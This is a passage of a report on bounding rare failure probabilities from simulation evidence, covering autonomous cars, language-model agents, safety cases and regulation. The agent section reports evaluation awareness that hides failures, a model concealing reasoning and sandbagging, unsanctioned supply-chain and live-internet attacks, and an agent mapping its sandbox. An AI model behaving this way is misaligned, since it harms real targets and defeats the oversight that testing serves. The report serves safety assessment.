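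| Simulation-gap function | the error changes gradually | no lower limit | no |
| Joint tail model | the fitted curve holds up to failure | no lower limit | no |

A bound of 0.3% is useful for a robot arm that drops one object in ten, or for a near-miss rate of a few per cent. Tens to thousands of real runs can correct a simulator's estimate of such rates. For a crash probability of 10⁻⁸, the methods that allow for the glare collision need hundreds of millions of real runs. The other methods can reach 10⁻⁸ only if their assumptions hold.

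Engineers can test some of these assumptions with much less effort than counting crashes would take. A few hours of continuous video at sunset would show whether the camera's misses are isolated or last for seconds, and track tests at closer intervals might reveal a jump in the simulator's error. One failed test is enough to reject an estimate such as 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, although a pass supports the assumption only for the conditions tested.

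## What changes when the system under test is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent carries out tasks such as answering customers, editing code or booking travel by generating text, including commands to other software. To simulate its work, engineers write prompts, connect the agent to tools that return prepared answers, have another language model play the user, and run everything in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from real systems. The operating distribution is whatever people will ask the agent to do after its release. Nobody has a record of these requests in advance, and they change as users find new uses for the agent and attackers adapt to it.

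Testers can run the actual model, and simulated text can be identical to real text, so simulating a language-model agent's inputs avoids some of the errors of simulating a camera's. The simulated environment can still differ from the real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's models. Two of them took control of the network in every completed run. But the network had no staff to respond to intruders, AISI had turned off one protection that worked badly with its virtual machines, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. All three probably made the task easier. The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and outdated software of a typical company, which could have made the task easier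 or harder.

A language model's output is also partly random, so the same request can end harmlessly a thousand times and then end in failure. Let q(x) be the probability that request x ends in failure. The failure probability per request is the average of q(x) over the operating distribution. Most of that average can come from rare requests with a high q or from common requests with a tiny q, and researchers have developed separate methods for the two cases.

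### Forecasting the most dangerous request

A chatbot that handles a billion requests a day would fail about ten times a day at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a few hundred or a few thousand requests. Their method is a form of extrapolation from near misses, with q(x) as the performance measure:

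1. Draw m requests from the operating distribution and find q for each. If failure means producing one particular text, the model's own word probabilities give q directly. Otherwise, generate many answers and count.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
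4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the highest q among 1,000 requests is 10⁻³ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. A line through those two points halves the exponent with every tenfold increase in the number of requests:

| Number of requests | Highest q expected among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
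| 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 42% |

One answer to each of the 1,000 requests would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find none. But the forecast depends heavily on a few requests. If the highest q were 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 18% to 1.7%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which requests are in the sample.

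The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a comparison that used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the requests.

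These tests extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect it to reach billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but that would add several more orders of magnitude. Extreme value estimates in simpler problems became unreliable over shorter extrapolations. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the simulated deployment from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when users or attackers change their requests.

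They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. They caution that such answers may not reflect a model's behavior on open-ended tasks, which is what matters for an agent.

### Kinds of request that the sample lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when this forecast goes wrong. It separates a noise term, whose distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale, from errors that depend on the shape of the model's tail. With ten scores, the noise tends to make the forecast too high. A tail heavier than the straight line assumes tends to make the forecast too low, and a lighter tail tends to make it too high.

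The forecast can be far too low when deployment contains a kind of request that the sample lacks. Suppose one request in 100 million makes the model likely to fail. An evaluation of a million requests has a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. As with the glare collision, the resulting failures can have a cause unrelated to the near misses in the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common requests carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common requests can succeed.

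They found the problem in real use as well as in theory. They took toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they randomly split 2,300 prompts into 250 for the forecast and 2,050 to check it. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it covered only about eight times as many prompts as it was based on. Jones and colleagues probably had fewer underestimates because a single language model wrote all their requests for a given substance, which would make the requests more alike than those of real users.

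Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, the training reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. But if a kind of request is also missing from the training inputs, it adds nothing to the error that the training reduces.

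### Rare answers to a single request

The forecast concerns differences between requests. For a single fixed request, a rare answer is hard to find because there are so many possible answers. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can generate about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, which are words or word fragments.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to this problem. The method samples from a copy of the model whose parameters have been altered to make the rare event common. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences between the copy and the original multiply. If the original gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the answer's weight is about 17,000, and one such answer can dominate the estimate. The training therefore penalises the copy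 for moving too far from the original at each token, and adjusts the penalty as it proceeds.

The tests covered more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depended on whether certain tokens appeared, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain Monte Carlo, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶, which 128 ordinary samples could not do.

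Yang and colleagues tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, and selected events whose probabilities they could check. Steering an agent towards a harmful act may be harder, because "the agent deleted important data" is either true or false of a run and doesn't measure how close a harmless run came. Their method therefore needs a substitute score that measures progress towards the event. A copy of the model trained on that score may find some routes to the failure and miss others, as other importance samplers do. An estimate for one request also doesn't show how often failures occur across all requests.

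### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

When testers cannot get q directly from word probabilities, they have to count failures over repeated attempts. This is usually the case for an agent that acts over many steps, because it can do the same harm in many ways. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows what testers cannot learn from such counts. The paper studies how often models solve problems, but the same mathematics applies when the "success" is an unwanted action.

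Suppose a model tries each of many problems once and solves half of them. It may have a 50% chance on every problem, or it may always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. After ten attempts per problem, the share still unsolved would be about 0.1% in the first case and 50% in the second. Adding more problems with one attempt each can't distinguish the two cases, but a second attempt at each problem can.

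The same ambiguity generally arises when n attempts per problem are used to predict the result after more than n. Singh and Singh prove that the counts determine only n averages of the distribution of success probabilities (the mean, the mean square and so on up to the nth power), and predictions for more attempts usually require further averages. They calculated the size of this ambiguity using a public data set with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. Even with an unlimited number of similar problems, 16 attempts at each would leave the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and the set of problems.

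A fitted curve gives a single answer by assuming values for the missing averages. In one of these comparisons, a commonly used curve understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. Running more attempts per problem helps more than using a better curve. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty shrank to about 3% for the two sets of mathematics results that had been the most ambiguous, and it almost disappeared for a third set.

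Requests that rarely trigger a dangerous action are hard to identify by testing. If a request leads to the action once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 16 attempts will not produce it, but a user who repeats the request 1,000 times will probably see it. Testing more requests 16 times each would give a more precise estimate of the share that do not produce the action in 16 attempts, but it would not show how many of those requests are harmless.

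### Estimating a failure without finding one

Sampling methods need to produce a failure, and curve fitting needs informative near misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of failure from the model's internal structure, without finding any input that causes one.

The calculation starts with a distribution over inputs and follows it through the network. The simplest version describes the values at each layer by a normal distribution with the right means and correlations, then finds the closest normal distribution for the next layer. A second network at the end labels the model's action as catastrophic or not. The estimate is the probability of the "catastrophic" label, which can be above zero even if no sampled input has led to a catastrophe.

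In the Center's example, the label applies only when 20 internal features are all strongly active. If each is active with probability 1/100, multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. This treats the features as independent, as did the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate for a camera that misses 20 images in a row. If one kind of request activates all 20 features, the true probability is roughly the frequency of that request.

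The Center recognises that its approximations can miss features that matter for rare events. The more elaborate version of its method learns features by reducing the average mismatch between two distributions, which may favour features that describe typical behaviour over a rarely active one such as "lethality". In the Center's experiments so far, the approach has not outperformed importance sampling. The approach also needs a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, which nobody yet knows how to build.

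### An agent that recognises the test

A language model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use, whereas a car's brakes work the same way whether or not the obstacle is real. The model receives the whole simulation as text, which may contain signs that it is a test. AISI uses the term *evaluation awareness* for a model recognising that it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour as a result. This change can hide the model's failures even if the simulator reproduces every relevant service correctly.

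Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, r₁ its failure rate in those runs, and r₂ its failure rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured failure rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in the same situations in real use is r₂. Suppose r₂ is 1% and the agent recognises 90% of tests. If it behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is 0.1%, ten times too low. But it might instead act more recklessly in tests it recognises, because it treats the consequences as unreal. If that raises r₁, its failure rate in those tests, to 10%, the measured rate is 9.1%, about nine times too high. Testers who see only the measured rate can't tell whether it is too low or too high.

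An agent's ability to recognise tests can mask rare failures much more than common ones. A situation that offers an agent an unusual chance to do serious harm may look more staged than an ordinary task. If the agent recognises 90% of all tests but 99.9% of tests that offer such a chance, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then testing understates the rate of these harmful failures by a factor of 1,000.

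The Alignment Research Center suggests a possible way to detect deliberate masking. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should occasionally mistake a test for real use and act harmfully, so its failure probability should be higher than a harmless model's, even if both are too small to observe. A rough estimate of these probabilities might be enough to tell the two models apart, so the Center's method would be especially useful here if it worked.

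Sandboxes can reveal a lot about who built them. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The sandbox therefore contained identifying clues, though an agent working on another task might not look for them.

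Measuring the effect on behaviour is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of a model released in September 2026, distinguishes two things testers can look for in a model's written reasoning. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result.

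Both measures depend on what the model writes down. According to the same document, Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could also deliberately perform badly without being detected. A fall in written metagaming from one model to the next could therefore mean that the newer model thinks about tests less often, or only that it writes about them less often.

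### Tests built from real use

Building a test from real work can make it harder to recognise. AISI has developed a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Monitoring flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol.

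Real tasks also bring the operating distribution closer to actual use, but these came from employees of an AI company, who may not ask for the same things as the public. If a particular failure never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the 3/n rule would put its probability below about one in 18,000 for tasks of that kind, but the simulation would provide little information about rarer failures. Like recorded traffic, replayed tasks include no response to anything the new model does differently.

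Data from real use can even be deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected difficult cases that its earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. These rates are useful for comparing models on hard cases, but OpenAI would also need to know how often such cases occur to estimate a failure probability. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

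### A simulated rate of 29.2%

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. All the targets were simulated, and the classifiers that normally block this activity were off.

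The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although other totals are possible. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and GPT-5.5 could still have a rate of up to 6%. This sampling error is noticeable but small compared with the uncertainty about what happens outside the simulation.

In deployment, the probability that a task ends in this kind of attack is roughly

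(share of tasks that resemble the test) × (attack rate in those tasks) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop it).

AISI's figure informs only the middle factor, the attack rate in tasks that resemble the test. Suppose the real rate is also 29.2%. If one task in a million resembles the test and safeguards miss 1% of attacks, the probability of a missed attack is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per task. If one in 10,000 resembles it and safeguards miss half, the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, some 5,000 times higher. The task frequencies and miss rates here are invented, and the simulation cannot show which pair is closer to the truth.

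The real attack rate may also differ from 29.2%. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. The test's design also affected the outcome. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

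Some evidence from outside a simulation comes from an accident. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, with access to the real internet so that they could download tools. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes AISI's report of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos and two to Sol. It also reports that the actions arose from a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent failures.

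The incident shows that such behaviour can reach real targets, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The agents were being tested on hacking with Sol's cyber classifiers disabled, and OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. The models may have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In another case, described by Axios, OpenAI models with accidental internet access broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company in their test. If they believed the site was simulated, we can infer little from their behaviour about what they would do to a target they knew was real.

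A different test reversed the order of the two models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts that result with the independent findings of simulated attacks by Astra. The two tests present different situations, and someone who had seen only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. OpenAI later revised its system card to clarify how its test relates to Astra's training. If Astra had trained on similar situations, its score of zero might show only that it had learned to handle those.

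Both tests also look for a kind of failure that testers already knew about. AISI says that earlier incidents are valuable for assessing a model, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no previous model has shown. It calls finding such failures an urgent and open technical question.

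## How small a probability can simulation evidence support?

When a simulated failure probability is tiny, even a slight chance that the simulator is wrong can account for most of the real risk, as in the earlier example of a masked glare collision.

### Adding doubt about the model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument has no hidden flaw. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the catastrophe happens, the total probability is

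P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For the car, suppose p_sim is 10⁻⁹ per cut-in. The analyst has a doubt of 10⁻³ about the simulator and thinks that the car would crash in one cut-in in 10,000 if the simulator is wrong. The total is then

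10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about 100 times p_sim. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering p_sim to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total. The same doubt would make no practical difference to an estimate of 1%.

If the simulator is wrong, the true probability of a failure estimated at 10⁻⁹ could be millions of times higher, but it can be lower by at most 10⁻⁹. Uncertainty about the simulator is therefore more of a reason to raise such a small estimate than to lower it. For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that this uncertainty could just as well mean the car is safer than estimated.

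The doubt about the simulator and the failure probability if it is wrong are both guesses, but leaving them out is also a guess. An analyst who presents 10⁻⁹ as the real probability is assuming either that the simulator is certainly right or that the car is just as safe if it is wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice.

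This reply justifies including the guesses, but it doesn't make them accurate. With p_sim fixed at 10⁻⁹, the total varies widely:

| Doubt about the simulator | Crash probability if it is wrong: 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

A range like this is more informative than any single entry, and past errors can help narrow it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so a doubt of 0.1% is probably optimistic even for published science. Ord and colleagues also describe an error in a search routine in the standard Java libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only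 with very long lists. A simulator could contain a similar error that appears only in the moments before a collision.

Ord and colleagues make the doubt easier to judge by dividing an argument into its theory, model and calculations, and multiplying the probabilities that each is good enough for the purpose. For the cut-in, the theory includes the mechanics of braking, the model includes tyre grip and the camera's response to light, and the calculations include the simulator's code. An analyst who is 99.99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the code has a total doubt of about 6%, mostly from the model. That doesn't seem excessive for an untested simulator, given how many hardware failures simulation missed in the robot-arm study.

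A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Using two simulators that omit the same mechanism reduces the doubt much less, because their flaws are not independent.

### The limits of testing

Software engineers reached a similar limit decades ago. Aviation authorities use a target of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

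In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no statistical method then available could establish very low failure probabilities without an impractical amount of testing. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix errors also required too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that the versions fail independently, which tests cannot confirm at such low probabilities.

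In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded that a system's clean record over a given period, without other evidence, supports only about even odds of another clean period of the same length. A simple Bayesian calculation gives the same result. If every failure probability is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of n more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half for large n. Adding evidence from design and good engineering practice supports stronger claims than tests alone, but in their view still not claims of ultra-high reliability.

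Simulation makes billions of trials affordable, but it does not overcome this limit, because the doubt about the simulator remains.

### The worst result compatible with stated beliefs

Bayesian methods can combine simulation with real tests, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the tests contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and few assessors can justify their choice of shape. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires assessors to state only a few beliefs about the failure rate. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the claim the least support.

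*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this to an assessor who has a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a demanding engineering goal. The assessor wants to claim the weaker bound p. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A car just above p violates the claim but is as likely as any such car can be to produce a clean record. The confidence in the claim is then about

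θ / [θ + (1 − θ) e^(−n(p − ε))].

For a claim of 10⁻⁸ per cut-in and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the number of failure-free real cut-ins needed for 95% confidence is:

| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Real cut-ins needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs about as many cut-ins as the 3/n rule requires. One who starts at 90% needs a quarter as many, the same saving as in the earlier comparison with RAND's calculation.

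Failure-free simulation runs can raise θ, as can evidence from design and verification. But if the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator is inadequate and has no other evidence, no number of simulation runs can justify a θ much above 90%.

The last row is a reason for caution. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road tests, because the claim does not limit how dangerous the car is in the remaining 5% of cases. The expected failure probability accounts for that danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that an assumption can be conservative for one such measure and not for another.

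The expected value can also replace one of the guesses in the model-doubt formula with real data. Suppose the real failure probability is x if the simulator is wrong. A large x would probably have caused a failure during the real tests, and a small x adds little risk. The worst value is about 1/n, so for a small doubt the expected failure probability is at most about

p_sim + doubt × 0.37/n.

With p_sim at 10⁻⁹, the worst cases are:

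| Real cut-ins without a failure | Doubt 0.1% | Doubt 5% | Doubt 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

These numbers are smaller than 3/n because they rely on the assessor's belief in the simulator. They are averages over that belief, so they don't guarantee a correct bound in 95% of cases. They also require that the real cut-ins be independent and drawn from the operating distribution, and that the software stay unchanged. Under those conditions, a million real cut-ins and a well-founded 5% doubt about the simulator would support an expected failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

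### Records that leave out the kind of failure

The guarantee of conservative Bayesian inference can fail if test records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. "Fidelity" in their title means the amount of detail in the record, not the accuracy of a simulator.

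Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure in the log makes no difference until a failure occurs. If the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred.

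The less informed assessor is more optimistic because an unlabelled failure could be a kind that a good monitor sometimes produces. Suppose a good monitor might raise occasional false alarms but practically never miss a danger. One missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes that kind of error, no number of later successes restores confidence. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible mixture of failure types and reporting the lowest.

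The same problem can arise when analysts compare a simulator with real crashes. If a log describes a crash only as a "collision", they may attribute it to late braking, which the simulator reproduces. If the log also shows that the camera lost the other vehicle in low sun, the crash is evidence that the simulator omits a failure mechanism.

Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. Failure-free decisions raised this assessor's confidence at first, but a much longer run of them eventually lowered it towards zero, because such a run can simply mean that conditions stayed easy.

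### Simulator infidelity in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery holds enough charge for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

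"Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems" (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a safety claim is false, such as a crash in a track test. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if nobody has checked the simulated camera in low sun, the car may still be safe in those conditions, but the simulation is not good evidence that it is.

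A safety case for the cut-in might claim that p_real is at most 10⁻⁸, citing a simulated estimate of 10⁻⁹. It could record the simulator's possible errors like this:

| The claim holds unless… | Evidence that could answer the defeater |
|---|---|
| the simulated tyres have too much grip | measured stopping distances on wet and dry roads, with a safety margin for the remaining error |
| the simulated camera handles low sun too well | recordings at sunset, and simulations with realistic periods of blindness at their measured frequency |
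| dangerous conditions coincide more often than in the simulator | road data on how often they occur together |
| the software fails to register some collisions | an independent check of every run for contact |
| the simulator omits a mechanism nobody has thought of | failure-free real operation, which limits how common the resulting failures can be |

If the engineers cannot resolve the camera defeater, they can keep the car off the road when the sun is low and claim safety only for the remaining conditions. They can never fully resolve every defeater, so the safety case has to include the doubt that remains.

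Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating that doubt as a research topic. Assessors often just judge whether the answers are adequate, which allows *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that reviewers write a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Gohar and colleagues offer their list of defeaters as a checklist. It includes "arguing from ignorance", such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Treating the absence of simulated glare collisions as proof that glare is harmless would be the same mistake.

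### What authorities require

The main official rules for virtual testing call for developers to document and validate their simulators and to define where the results apply. They do not appear to set a required accuracy for rare-event estimates.

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It is still in force, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, left its principles for assessing simulations unchanged. They cover five properties:

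- what the simulation can do, and the risks of using it;
- how accurately it reproduces real data;
- whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- what training and experience its users need;
- whether it suits the car and its intended operating conditions.

Assessors examine how the manufacturer manages the simulator, the team's expertise, the origin of the data, and the work on verification, validation and uncertainty. They compare the quality achieved with the quality required to determine the range of conditions in which the simulator can support the safety assessment. Approval also requires tests on a track and on real roads, which the approval authority must conduct or witness. The regulation lists low sunlight that dazzles cameras as an example of a critical condition, so a manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that glare was unforeseeable.

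A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative safety criterion for bringing the car to market, but manufacturers may use other measures if they show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport. Under the 3/n rule, supporting that rate takes 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme limits most fully automated vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles each driving eight hours a day would need nearly seven years to accumulate those hours. A manufacturer seeking approval before then must rely partly on simulation and other evidence, and the footnote does not specify how accurate that evidence must be.

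The United Nations vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a matching Global Technical Regulation for countries, including the United States and China, that are not party to the agreement on UN Regulations. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official of the responsible UN working party who expected January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption.

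The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests meet credibility criteria and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The rules combine simulation with track tests, road tests, a safety case and monitoring after release. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the technical regulation relies on the safety case instead of a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A separate guidance document covers simulation credibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as a draft, with a revised version due before the working party in September 2026.

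NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, takes a similar approach for spaceflight and engineering decisions. Teams rate factors such as validation, input data quality and the treatment of uncertainty from 0 to 4, and report the ratings alongside the simulation's results. The standard does not translate a rating into a smallest credible probability, so the people responsible for each decision have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support it.
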